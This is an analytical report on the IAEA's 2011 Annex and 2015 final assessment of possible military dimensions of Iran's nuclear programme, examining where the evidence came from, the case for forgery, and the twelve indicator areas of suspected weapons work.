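# The IAEA's assessments of possible military dimensions to Iran's nuclear programme, 2011 to 2015

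## Iran's nuclear file and who judges it

In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based organisation that inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, published fourteen pages on work in Iran that looked like preparation for a nuclear weapon. Iran had already dismissed much of the evidence as forged, and its officials called the new report politically motivated. The IAEA issued its final assessment in December 2015, and its governing board closed the matter without ruling on whether Iran had broken its obligations.

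The IAEA used the phrase "possible military dimensions" for signs that a nuclear programme Iran declared as civilian had included work towards a bomb. In the 2011 Annex, fourteen pages attached to its regular report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011), the Agency dated the organised part of that work to before the end of 2003 and judged the information behind this account to be "overall, credible". Its inspectors therefore had to reconstruct work done eight or more years earlier, which Iran's government denied. Others then had to decide what the findings amounted to in law, and this division between inspecting and deciding shaped much of the file's history.

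### What a weapons programme needs

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a device built around it, and a way to carry the device to a target, usually a missile. Fissile material means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither exists in nature in useful quantities, so the state must enrich uranium or irradiate it in a reactor to make plutonium. Christopher Hobbs, a physicist at King's College London who wrote about the Iranian file in early 2012, describes producing fissile material as the main hurdle, though building the warhead is also complex. Specialists call research on the warhead weaponization.

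Each of these is dual-use, meaning it also has uses outside nuclear weapons. Power reactors burn fissile material, many experiments that would help a warhead designer also serve industry or conventional arms, and missiles carry ordinary explosives. Hobbs concludes that nobody can definitively infer a weapons programme from progress in these areas, and points out that a state may want this ambiguity. It can build a civilian industry that would let it make a weapon within weeks or a couple of years, without actually making one. Analysts call this strategy nuclear hedging. They once applied the term to Japan, South Korea and Germany, until more openness and wider inspection eased their concerns. Hobbs read the 2011 report as a sign that Iran was moving slowly towards a hedging position.

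The IAEA wrote that some of the activities in the 2011 Annex had civilian as well as military applications, while others were "specific to nuclear weapons". Its analysts look for indicators, which are observable activities that point, strongly or weakly, to weapons development.

Fissile material and weaponization also leave different traces. Inspectors can weigh uranium, seal it and find particles of it on walls. Much of the work on weaponization can be done without nuclear material, using computer models and tests with substitute substances.

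### The treaty, the agreement and the protocol

The rules Iran accepted deal mostly with nuclear material. The basic text, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, dates from 1 July 1968. Under the treaty, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties, including Iran, promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. Article IV preserves their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Article III requires each of them to conclude a safeguards agreement with the Agency, whose inspectors then verify that nobody is moving nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons, which is called diversion. Iran's safeguards agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974.

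Article II forbids making a weapon, while the safeguards in Article III apply to nuclear material. An engineer who works out how a warhead would behave, without handling any uranium, may be helping his government to break Article II in a way that no measurement of uranium will reveal. In September 2005 the Agency's Director General, who heads its staff, reported that the Agency's legal authority to pursue possible weapons-related activity "is limited". The Board of Governors, the Agency's governing body, repeated his words that month in its resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2005).

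Even where there is material to find, checking what a state has declared is very different from looking for what it has not declared, because the declared items are a limited set that inspectors can finish checking. By November 2011 Iran had declared 15 nuclear facilities and nine smaller locations in hospitals. At Natanz, the main enrichment plant, the Agency kept the machines and the uranium under seals and surveillance, took environmental samples and concluded that the plant had operated as Iran declared.

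Iran wrote to the Agency in February 2008 that it was not doing any reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from irradiated fuel. In October 2011 inspectors visited a research reactor in Tehran and a laboratory for medical isotopes, the two places whose shielded equipment they had been monitoring. Afterwards the Agency could confirm the absence of reprocessing only at those two sites and the others to which it had access. It could not say whether reprocessing was taking place elsewhere in the country.

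The IAEA calls checking declarations a test of correctness and looking for undeclared activity a test of completeness. It holds that a safeguards agreement of Iran's type authorises and requires it to do both, and that the Board has confirmed this repeatedly since as early as 1992. *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (Arms Control Law, 2013) reports that the Director General nonetheless invited the Board in 1995 to confirm that safeguards should provide "maximum assurance" of both correctness and completeness.

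He made that request as part of a reform that produced the Additional Protocol, a further agreement under which a state gives the Agency more information and lets its inspectors into more places. The Board approved Iran's protocol in November 2003, and Iran signed it on 18 December. Iran applied it provisionally until February 2006 and had still not brought it into force by 2011. As a result, the Agency's 2011 report said that it continued to verify that Iran had not diverted declared material, but could give no "credible assurance" that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. The Agency therefore could not conclude that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

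Iran and the Agency had a separate dispute over early notice of new plants. In February 2003 Iran agreed to tell the Agency about a new facility as soon as it decided to build one, and in March 2007 it stopped doing so. The Agency maintained that Iran could not drop the rule on its own. In September 2009 Iran disclosed a third enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom. By Hobbs's account, the United States, Britain and France presented evidence days later that the plant had been under construction for years.

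### Who reports, who decides, who can compel

The Director General and the staff make up the Secretariat, which inspects, analyses and reports. Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, they may not take instructions from any government. However, the Director General is subject to the control of the Board, which appoints him for four years with the approval of the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all member states.

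The Board consists of 35 member states. The outgoing Board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology, with some regional spread, and the General Conference elects the other 22. Each member has one vote, and decisions outside the budget normally need only a simple majority of those present and voting. A finding against a state is therefore a vote among other states, several of which will have interests in the outcome.

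Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute governs what happens when a state breaks its safeguards obligations. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy whatever non-compliance "it finds to have occurred", and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The roles overlap somewhat, because inspectors also have to determine whether the state is complying. In Iran's case the Secretariat wrote of "failures" and left the formal finding to the Board. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* argues that the final steps can be taken one after another or all at once, which lets the Board find a breach and delay reporting it. Under Article III.B.4, the Agency also notifies the Security Council whenever its work raises questions within the Council's competence, even without a finding of breach.

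The Security Council can compel states to act, because all UN members agree to carry out its decisions and it can impose sanctions. When the Board sought information about suspected weapons work in 2005, it could only urge Iran to allow access to individuals, procurement papers, dual-use equipment and certain military workshops. It admitted that these measures went beyond the formal requirements of both the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. In resolution 1929 of 2010, the Council reaffirmed that Iran was obliged to cooperate on possible military dimensions and to give the Agency access without delay to all the sites, equipment, persons and documents the Agency requested. After that, the limit on the Agency's authority that the Director General had described in 2005 mattered much less, at least formally.

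### The file from 2002 to 2015

In late 2002, public reports emerged that Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors need. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, was the first to reveal Natanz, more than a decade after Iran began working on enrichment.

In 2003 and 2004, inspectors confirmed that Iran had failed to report nuclear material, had processed and used undeclared material, and had not declared the places where it did so. The experiments went back to the late 1970s and early 1980s, continued into the 2000s, and included plutonium separation. Security Council Report's *February 2006 Monthly Forecast* (2006), from an independent group that follows the Council, counts fifteen failures in the Agency's report of 15 November 2004. In October 2003 Iran announced a policy of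 full disclosure. It let inspectors visit the locations they requested, made people available for interview, and acknowledged that entities linked to its Ministry of Defence had taken part in some of the undeclared work. It also admitted contacts with a clandestine network that sold nuclear technology.

On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, with 22 votes for, one against and 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA (2005). The resolution bases the finding on breaches of the safeguards agreement, involving undeclared material and facilities, that a Secretariat report had described on 10 November 2003. The Board did not find that Iran had worked on a weapon, and described itself as "uncertain of Iran's motives". Security Council Report instead summarises the failures as essentially Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment-related work and to ratify the Additional Protocol. The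 Board did complain of both, but in the preamble. Iran's resumption of enrichment-related work in August 2005 is better read as explaining the timing of the finding, since the Board had known about the breaches for 22 months.

On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, according to RFE/RL's *IAEA Final Resolution*. It had put off the report the previous September "to give Iran yet another opportunity to choose diplomacy over confrontation", according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006). The Council received all the Agency's reports and resolutions on Iran with the United Nations' *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2006). That same month Iran gave notice that it would no longer apply the Additional Protocol. The Council first required Iran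 to halt certain nuclear activities and then, when Iran did not, passed a series of sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

In August 2007 Iran and the Agency agreed a work plan for the questions still open. By February 2008 the Agency had declared six issues closed, completed or no longer outstanding, but the suspected weapons work remained unresolved. The central issue was the "alleged studies" documentation, over a thousand pages that a member state had supplied and that the Agency learned of in 2005. The Agency also had questions about how Iran had acquired a document on making uranium metal components, what military-related institutes had been buying and researching, and whether defence companies had made nuclear equipment. It showed Iran some of the material between February and May 2008. Iran answered with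 a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but rejected the allegations as fabricated. Iran did not engage substantively with the subject after August 2008.

Iran and the Agency then disagreed about whether the work plan was finished. In May 2011 Fereydoun Abbasi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, offered to take further questions once the Agency had declared the plan fully implemented and returned to routine inspections. The Director General, Yukiya Amano, replied that he could do neither while the concerns about military dimensions remained.

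On 8 November 2011, Amano sent the Board the report with the 2011 Annex, which covered twelve areas of suspected work. The Security Council had asked in 2010 for copies of all his reports on Iran, and its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2011) circulated this one under the same date. Ten days later the Board expressed "deep and increasing concern" in a resolution.

On 14 July 2015, the Agency and Iran agreed on a Road-map with deadlines for resolving the remaining issues. Iran and six powers concluded a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the same day. The Secretariat delivered its final assessment on 2 December, and the Board closed the matter that month.

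On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, based on a new finding of non-compliance from June 2025 (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). By 19 November, Iran had still not let inspectors back into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

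## Where the evidence came from and how its credibility was tested

IAEA inspectors had nothing to weigh or sample for most of the work described in the 2011 Annex, so they relied on documents, electronic files and interviews. Much of this information came from other governments. In the five paragraphs of Section B of the Annex, the IAEA explained what evidence it had and why it considered it credible.

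### What the Agency had

The alleged studies documentation, the largest item of evidence, contains letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings on three subjects: a project to make "green salt", a uranium compound used in producing feed for enrichment; tests of high explosives and detonators; and changes to the nose of the Shahab-3, an Iranian missile, so that it could carry a new payload. The Agency placed this work under the AMAD Plan, an organised effort that, according to member states, senior Iranian officials stopped in late 2003. Most of the Agency's detailed information on the plan came from this documentation. Iran denies that the plan existed.

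In the Annex, the Agency identified the supplier of the documents only as a "Member State". Iran says it was the United States. Common Dreams (2008), a news website, reported that US intelligence had acquired the documents in 2004 from an unknown source, mostly as electronic files allegedly stolen from an Iranian researcher's laptop.

More than ten member states gave the Agency other material, including procurement information, financial records, records of foreign travel by people said to have taken part, health and safety paperwork, and documents on how to manufacture certain explosive components. The Agency wrote that this material "tends to corroborate" the alleged studies and also covers activities well beyond them.

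The Agency gathered some evidence itself, from published articles, satellite images and inspections. It also spoke to several people who had been involved in relevant work in Iran. In 2007 it interviewed a member of the clandestine network that had sold Iran enrichment technology, and he said that Iran had received information on the design of a nuclear explosive.

Iran's own statements were the last source. Iran had admitted receiving a 15-page document on making uranium metal components from the clandestine supply network. It said it had never asked for the document, and Pakistan confirmed that an identical one existed there. This part of the record did not depend on trusting an intelligence service. The Agency also counted Iran's behaviour against it. Iran had cleared a defence research site at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran around the end of 2003, saying it did so to return the land to the city.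 It had also tended to admit to nuclear facilities only after others had found them. This conduct is a reason to doubt Iran's denials, but it cannot show that any particular document is real.

### The tests

The Agency relied first on the independence of its sources. If several people who have not been in contact describe the same project, a shared mistake or a single lie is unlikely to explain why their accounts agree. In one case the Agency described its checks in some detail. It confirmed through three separate routes, including the expert himself, that a foreign explosives expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002.

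The Agency also checked whether the sources agreed on technical content, on the people and organisations involved, and on dates. Such details help test credibility because a source can get them wrong, for example by placing an engineer at the wrong institute or dating a test before its equipment had arrived. It found the information "overall consistent" on all three, which leaves room for some disagreement in the detail.

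Agency staff then held several meetings with officials from the state that had supplied the material on the alleged studies. They sought to clarify the material and learn more about its underlying sources, and they asked about the forensic examination the state had carried out. The Agency did not publish the answers.

The Agency's remaining argument concerned the volume and complexity of the documents. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the Director General reported that the Agency had told Iran the documentation was comprehensive and detailed enough "to be taken seriously", particularly since Iran had accepted some of it as accurate. By 2011 the Agency also stressed that the documents were technically interconnected, showed work developing over time, and included the routine correspondence a formal programme produces. A forger would have had to invent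 all of this and keep it consistent, and each additional page would have added another chance of error.

That is a good argument against forgery by someone with few resources, but a weaker one against forgery by a state that employs weapons engineers, which is what Iran alleged. The Agency had encountered skilled forgeries before. Robert Kelley, who went to Iraq as an inspector in 1991 and again before the 2003 invasion, told Democracy Now! (2014) that in 1995 people had tried to derail the Agency's work there with forged documents, which he called "extremely good forgeries".

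### Project 5 and Project 111

A link between two projects in the documents shows what the Agency meant by consistency. The green salt work was labelled Project 5.13, and the Agency judged it to be part of a larger Project 5, meant to supply uranium for a secret enrichment programme. The missile work was Project 111. On the Agency's reading, Iran would have turned the enriched uranium into metal for the warhead that Project 111 was preparing to fit to a missile. The chemistry and the missile engineering might each have had another purpose on their own, but with this link the documents describe one plan running from uranium to a weapon.

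In May 2008 the Agency could not show Iran that green salt was connected to the explosives or missile work. Iran emphasised this in a note that appears in the IAEA's *Сообщение от 28 сентября 2008 года, полученное от Постоянного представительства* (2008). The note quoted an Agency paper of 13 May 2008, according to which the Agency had given or shown Iran no document establishing an administrative link between them. Iran took this as proof that the collection was not coherent. By November 2011 the Agency had been shown documents that did connect Project 5 with Project 111.

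The new documents made the account more coherent but did less to show that it was authentic. The Agency did not disclose who had shown it the documents or when. Iran's note had been public since October 2008, so anyone forging documents after that would have known which gap to fill. But a real programme would also leave such documents, and a government protecting an agent might well hold them back at first, so their late arrival is consistent with either explanation.

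### Iran's reply

Iran gave the Agency its 117-page answer on 14 May 2008. The answer concentrated on the documents' form and format. Iran also objected that it had seen only electronic versions and had no copies with which to prove they were forged. It added that settling some of the questions would expose secrets about its conventional forces and missiles. The Agency expressed regret that it could not hand over copies.

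Iran and the Agency disagree about what Iran conceded. According to the Agency, Iran confirmed some names and acknowledged the existence of letters and contracts involving Kimia Maadan, a company named in the green salt papers. Iran also told the Agency that it had developed fast-acting detonators, for civil and conventional military use. ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, repeated the point about the names to the Board on 22 September 2008. Six days later, in the note quoted above, Iran listed several "incorrect quotations", including the claim that it had confirmed some of the information. It added that any forger would use real names to be convincing.

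Iran has a point, because correct names would be expected in both genuine documents and a competent fake. A correct detail that no outsider could have known would be much stronger evidence of authenticity, but the Agency did not say whether any of the details Iran accepted were of that kind.

In August 2008 the Agency asked Iran to mark which parts of the documentation were true and which were fabricated. It also asked for the originals of the Kimia Maadan letters and for access to people named in the papers, and it offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets. Iran complained that the request for originals was one-sided, because Agency staff had questioned a fold and mismatched fonts in Iran's own copies while the Agency gave Iran no originals of the documents used to accuse it.

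In its reply to the 2011 report, published in the IAEA's *Communication du 8 décembre 2011 reçue de la mission permanente* (2012), Iran complained that the Agency was asking a state to prove its innocence against papers that nobody had authenticated. Iran read the Director General's August 2009 report as already conceding that the Agency could not confirm their authenticity. It also maintained that the 2007 work plan required it only to give an assessment, and that it had done so. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, answered that the work plan obviously covered the alleged studies and that calling them baseless did not settle the matter.

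A court would probably side with Iran on the burden of proof, but the Agency had to say whether it could assure other states that Iran had no undeclared programme. An unexplained file of this size is a reason to withhold that assurance, even if nobody can prove the file genuine.

### The case for forgery

The journalist and historian Gareth Porter makes the fullest argument that the documents are fakes, in an essay he wrote after interviewing Olli Heinonen in November 2010. Heinonen had run the Agency's safeguards department for most of the period in question. Porter lists eight indicators of fraud and concludes that the documents "cannot possibly be authentic". Heinonen told Porter that he did not claim the documents were genuine. Porter also cites several accounts of Agency officials, some in the office of the then Director General Mohamed ElBaradei, who thought the documents were forged.

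Porter's most concrete objection is that a secret programme would be unlikely to redesign a missile nose the military was abandoning. The drawings show the Shahab-3 with its original nose, but in August 2004 Iran flight-tested a missile with a nose of a different shape. Michael Elleman, lead author of a study of Iran's missiles for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, estimated that Iran had introduced the new design two to five years before that test. That would have been before March 2003, the date of the earliest warhead papers in the collection.

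Heinonen agreed that the drawings showed the old shape. He suggested that the group answered to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, identified in the documents as head of the programme, and worked apart from the regular missile engineers, and that it might have received its orders before the change. Porter replies with a letter of March 2003 from the same collection, in which Fakhrizadeh asks an Iranian missile manufacturer for data. The letter weakens the idea of an isolated team. But Iran declared the Shahab-3 operational in July 2003, so engineers who fitted a payload to it that spring were working on the missile the country said it had. The mismatch counts somewhat in favour of forgery but falls well short of proof.

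Porter also doubts that the military would have worked on uranium conversion, because Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation had chosen a process years earlier and had been building a plant at Esfahan since 1999. A plausible answer is that a plant under the Agency's seals is little use to a secret enrichment programme. In February 2008 Heinonen conceded that the green salt flow sheet contained "technical inconsistencies". These errors are harder to interpret, because either an inexperienced contractor or a careless forger could have made them. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Porter that people who had read the documents did not know what to make of them, with only three projects and so many pieces missing.

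Porter also infers from the project numbers that a forger borrowed a real code name. Documents that Iran supplied in early 2008 showed that the civilian organisation had used the name "project 5/15" for an ore-processing plant since August 1999, more than two years before the supposed military programme formally began. Kimia Maadan had worked on that plant for the civilian organisation. Heinonen replied that the Agency knew of other Kimia Maadan contracts that it had left out of its reports. In 2011 the Agency added that, according to several member states, the company had served as a cover for the AMAD Plan while helping the civilian organisation with procurement. If true, this would make the overlapping numbers unsurprising, but it again rests on governments the Agency did not name.

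Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, pointed out that the missile papers bore no security classification, date-of-receipt stamps or office seals. A senior Agency official told Porter that the missing marks were no "killer argument", because intelligence services strip them from papers before sharing them, to protect their sources. Heinonen offered another explanation, that a document copied straight from the computer where it was typed has no stamps yet. When Porter asked whether the Agency had requested the originals, Heinonen declined to answer.

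Porter concludes from that refusal that nobody had tried to check. The Agency later reported that its staff had met the supplying state and asked about forensics and sources, which suggests that he went too far. Still, the Agency never reported seeing an original. In 2003 it had exposed forged papers about uranium sales from Niger to Iraq by examining their form, format, contents and signature. Staff waited weeks for the US government to provide a copy, then found the fraud within a few hours.

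Accounts of how the documents left Iran also kept changing. Officials first spoke of a stolen laptop, but a senior Agency official later said that this account had been "walked back". In 2009 Albright's institute reported that German intelligence had recruited an Iranian whose wife smuggled the files out. A German foreign ministry official had attributed them to "an Iranian dissident group". Porter notes that the agent was supposedly caught in 2003, although four of the missile papers concern work finished in early 2004. He theorises that Israel forged the documents and passed them on through an exiled opposition group. He supports this with motive, opportunity and past contacts between the two, but has no direct evidence of forgery. Confused cover stories are common when a real agent needs protection, so the changing accounts are weak evidence about whether the papers are authentic.

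Kelley's criticism was narrower than Porter's. He told The Real News Network that the alleged studies were "pretty well-sourced American documents" and showed that Iran had run a programme for a long time. He objected to the new material in the 2011 report, which he said amounted to about three paragraphs, one of them based on information he called clearly tainted.

### Three reports, or one report three times

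Much of this dispute depends on how many separate origins the evidence had. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates about Iran.

Suppose an analyst starts at even odds on whether a state ran a weapons project, then receives a report that would certainly exist if the state were guilty and would have a one in four chance of existing, through error or forgery, if it were innocent. The report is four times as likely to exist if the state is guilty, so the odds of guilt rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Two more equally reliable reports, each with its own origin, would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent.

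If all three reports come from the same origin, the second and third would have appeared whether the first was true or false, so they add nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If the three reports have two origins between them, the odds are 16 to 1.

Likewise, a thousand pages from one supplier cannot count as a thousand reports, because one forger could have written them all. Their bulk helps only by making forgery less likely. If it cuts the chance of such a file appearing about an innocent state from one in four to one in ten, the odds rise from 4:1 to 10:1, still far short of what three separate origins would give.

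The Agency disclosed little that would let an outsider do this calculation for Iran. It said that "more than ten" states had supplied information, and for many individual claims it noted whether the information came from one state, two or several. It did not name the states or report whether they had gathered their information separately or passed on one another's. Governments that cooperate on intelligence routinely share it. *Iran's Nuclear Ambitions* (Berger and Chalmers, 2011), an analysis for the London defence institute RUSI, attributed the similarity between the Annex and a 2007 US intelligence estimate to common sources. Treating that estimate as independent confirmation may therefore mean counting the same evidence twice.

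The 2008 exchange is a rare source on where individual documents came from. The Agency had written that the documentation appeared to derive "from multiple sources over different periods of time". Iran answered that the United States had supplied every document on the Agency's list except number 18, three pages of diagrams that the Agency said it had received from another source in 2008. Both statements can be true because one government may pass on papers from several agents.

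Document 18 concerned an explosives experiment, and the Agency noticed that some of its dimensions matched those in the missile papers. Iran objected that the document contained no Persian and nothing to connect it with Iran. If its supplier obtained it without American help, the match is about the best evidence in the public record that the document and the missile papers came from independent sources. The Agency did not disclose whether the supplier had such help.

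### What "overall, credible" covers

The Agency called the information behind its analysis "overall, credible", a judgement on the information as a whole rather than on each document or claim, and the support for individual claims varies widely. The Agency believed it had a good understanding of Iran's activities up to the end of 2003 but admitted to having less information about later years. Global Issues' *Nuclear Watchdog Details Pre-2003 Weapons Research* attributes the allegation of work after 2004 on a neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction, to a single unnamed state, and the allegation of computer modelling in 2008 and 2009 to two. Heinonen (2011), in *Building on the Opportunity of the IAEA Report on Iran*, accepted the Annex's main account and likewise wrote that gaps remained in the Agency's knowledge.

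Kelley recalls in *Nuclear Arms Charge Against Iran Is No Slam Dunk* that in 2009 the Agency received two pages about a neutron initiator that purported to come from Iran. ElBaradei rejected them because they had no chain of custody, clear source, markings or date. They also contained errors that suggested the writer was not a native speaker of Farsi. *The Times* of London then published the document, and one of its columnists later explained that the Persian text it printed was a retyped version of parts of the original.

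## The twelve areas of suspected weapons work

Much of the work described in the 2011 Annex might have had a purpose other than building a weapon. Even if the evidence was credible, the Agency still needed a way to tell which activities pointed to a weapon, and how strongly.

### The indicator method

IAEA analysts list the steps a state must complete to build a nuclear device, work out what observable activities would accompany each step, and search the evidence for those activities. In 2011 the IAEA presented this method as part of the structured approach it applies to every state with a safeguards agreement like Iran's.

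Iran was enriching uranium and the Agency saw no sign that it was considering extracting plutonium, so the analysts concentrated on an implosion device using highly enriched uranium. In such a device, conventional explosives squeeze a core of fissile material until it can sustain a chain reaction. Ten of the Annex's twelve areas are technical steps toward building this weapon, from finding a source of uranium to fitting the finished device on a missile. Any project of this size would also need the other two, management and procurement.

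A fixed list is useful partly because it shows where evidence is missing. In 2008 the Director General told the Board that, apart from the uranium metal document, the Agency had no information on Iranian design or manufacture of a weapon's nuclear components, on a neutron initiator, or on the related physics. By 2011 the Agency had some information on all three.

The method also has the weakness that it lists activities because a weapons programme would include them, even if they are common elsewhere. Analysts therefore have to ask separately who else does them and why.

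Agency experts, one of them a nuclear weapons specialist, had earlier drafted an internal assessment of the records from 2004 and before. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) published excerpts. According to Common Dreams (2009), the draft relied almost entirely on intelligence documents that had caused a serious conflict among the Agency's staff.

Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found the Annex remarkable for its scope and detail. In *Iran's Nuclear Program and the IAEA*, he also pointed out that the Agency covered the steps towards a device and its delivery but did not say whether Iran's leaders had decided to build one. A list of technical steps cannot settle that question, because a state that only wanted the option of building a weapon might take many of the same steps.

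### What the Agency reported in 2011 and concluded in 2015

The Agency kept the twelve headings for its final assessment. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), its staff analysed all the information in each area, then assessed it as a whole, looking at its nature, amount and coherence over time.

| Area | What the Agency reported in the 2011 Annex | What it concluded in the 2015 final assessment |
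|---|---|---|
| 1. Management | Defence bodies ran the work from the late 1980s, later under the AMAD Plan. Senior officials halted the plan in late 2003, and some work resumed afterwards. | Before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating weapons-relevant work. Later activities were not part of a coordinated effort. |
| 2. Procurement | People linked to the AMAD Plan bought, or tried to buy, useful dual-use equipment, partly through cover companies. | The Agency had no new information, and none about attempts after 2007. |
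| 3. Nuclear material | Iran worked on a uranium source for a secret enrichment programme. | The Agency found no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had declared late. |
| 4. Nuclear components | Iran held the uranium metal document, may have received more advanced design information, and did preparatory work without nuclear material. | The Agency found no activities it could trace directly to the document or to the supply network's design information. |
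| 5. Detonators | Iran developed fast-acting detonators, which have few non-nuclear uses. | The detonators have features relevant to a nuclear device, but civilian and conventional military use is growing. |
| 6. Setting off the explosive | Iran had a system for setting off an explosive charge evenly over its surface, and tested it on a large scale in 2003. | The technology has features relevant to a nuclear device and a small number of other uses. |
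| 7. Tests with a stand-in core | Iran made simulated weapon components and installed a large explosives chamber at the Parchin military site. | The evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, and Iran's alterations seriously undermined verification. |
| 8. Computer modelling | Two member states reported that Iran had modelled a nuclear device in 2008 and 2009. | Iran modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, in incomplete and fragmented calculations. |
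| 9. Neutron initiator | Member states reported work on components, possible experiments, and possible further work after 2004. | The Agency gave no overall conclusion. It had found one indicator weaker than it previously thought. |
| 10. Preparing a test | Iran tried out firing equipment over long distances and held a document on arrangements for a nuclear test. | The Agency had no new information. |
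| 11. Fitting a missile | Engineers studied how to fit a new payload into the Shahab-3 missile in 2002 and 2003. | Two workshops named in the documents exist. The Agency had no other new information. |
| 12. Firing system | Engineers worked on a system to explode the payload in the air or on impact. | The Agency had no new information. |

Chin and Lincy (2015), in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work*, complain that for most of the twelve areas the Agency only repeated its 2011 evidence. In five of them (procurement, the initiator, test preparation, the missile and the firing system) it did not judge whether the suspected work had taken place. The evidence on the missile and the firing system comes mainly from the alleged studies documentation, so the Agency closed its inquiry without endorsing or rejecting the most disputed documents in the file.

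### How specific the indicators are

The areas differ greatly in how many innocent explanations they allow, and the modelling allows the fewest. In 2011 the Agency wrote that it was unclear what use such studies could have other than for a nuclear explosive. There is also no obvious civilian reason to draw up safety arrangements for a nuclear test, or to shape uranium metal into parts for a weapon's core.

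The Agency also called hydrodynamic experiments "strong indicators of possible weapon development". In these tests, engineers detonate conventional explosives around a substitute for the core to see whether the material behaves as the design predicts.

The detonators and the system for setting off an explosive charge, which the Agency calls multipoint initiation, are dual-use. An implosion device needs explosives to go off almost simultaneously, and so do some conventional munitions and industrial tools. In 2011 the Agency called the non-nuclear uses of such detonators "few", but in 2015 it acknowledged that these uses were growing. Kelley objected that the market had been expanding since the 1940s and that commercial firms had produced millions of the detonators. To his knowledge, none had gone into a nuclear weapon. If he is right, the Agency gave this indicator too much weight in 2011.

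The evidence of weapons work was stronger for multipoint initiation. Nuclear-weapon states had told the Agency that some known nuclear explosive devices use the specific concept that Iran had allegedly obtained. Iran eventually said that it had used the technology for conventional munitions, in flat and cylindrical arrangements, and denied having used it in the spherical arrangement that an implosion device needs.

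The procurement is much less specific to weapons work. The Annex lists high-speed cameras, fast electronic switches, radiation detectors and training courses, all of which the Agency said also had civilian uses. The project to obtain uranium is also hard to interpret. An undeclared source of uranium could supply a weapons programme, but the Agency concluded in 2015 that Iran's process design was technically flawed and worse than what its declared industry already had. Iran's ambassador made a similar argument in 2008, dismissing the plans as one man's "lousy drawings".

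The facts on which Iran and the Agency agreed were mostly the weakest evidence of a weapons programme. Iran admitted developing the detonators but denied modelling a nuclear device. The strength of the detonator evidence depends on how many states without a weapons programme would also have developed them. If half of comparable states would, to take an illustrative figure, this undisputed work only doubles the odds of a weapons programme. The strength of the modelling evidence depends on whether the report is true, so however specific the activity is to weapons work, the evidence can be no stronger than its source.

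Dual-use activities are stronger evidence of weapons work when they occur together. Many states make fast detonators, but far fewer would also develop multipoint initiation, test it with stand-in cores and redesign a missile to carry a payload of matching size. The combination matters only if the same people were doing all of it for the same purpose, because different institutes in a country with a large defence industry might take up these subjects separately. The Agency's case therefore depended heavily on the management structure, although having one is not in itself a sign of a weapon.

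### The AMAD Plan and the halt order

According to member states, Iran began secret procurement in the late 1980s and then set up an undeclared programme through the Physics Research Centre, a defence body at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. Iran confirmed that it founded the centre in 1989. It said the centre's purpose was to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents and to advise the defence ministry, and that this work stopped in 1998.

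According to member states, the centre's activities had come under the AMAD Plan by the late 1990s or early 2000s. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was the plan's executive officer and ran it from the "Orchid Office", which the Agency thought might be named after a street in Tehran. Most of the work appeared to date from 2002 and 2003.

Member states told the Agency that senior officials then issued a halt order in late 2003, which stopped the plan "rather abruptly". These states attributed the decision to concern about security in Iraq, which the United States had invaded that March, and in neighbouring countries. Staff stayed behind to record what each project had achieved. Workers later cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of the nature of the work.

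If this account is right, inspectors who arrived years later should have expected to find very little, so clean buildings could not count against it. That made the account harder to test. But the records that staff compiled should exist somewhere. In *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2018) studied records that Israel had seized from an Iranian archive and concluded that the 2003 change divided the programme into covert and overt parts.

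In 2011 the Agency reported, citing member states, that some activities had resumed under a new defence organisation, again led by Fakhrizadeh. It had at least seven research centres, which drew on university laboratories and students. The centres worked openly on projects with conventional military uses, some of which also had possible nuclear applications. This arrangement would make the indicator method much less useful, because each project would have an ordinary explanation that colleagues believed. Fakhrizadeh became head of a Tehran university in 2008 and, according to one member state, was leading another defence research organisation by 2011.

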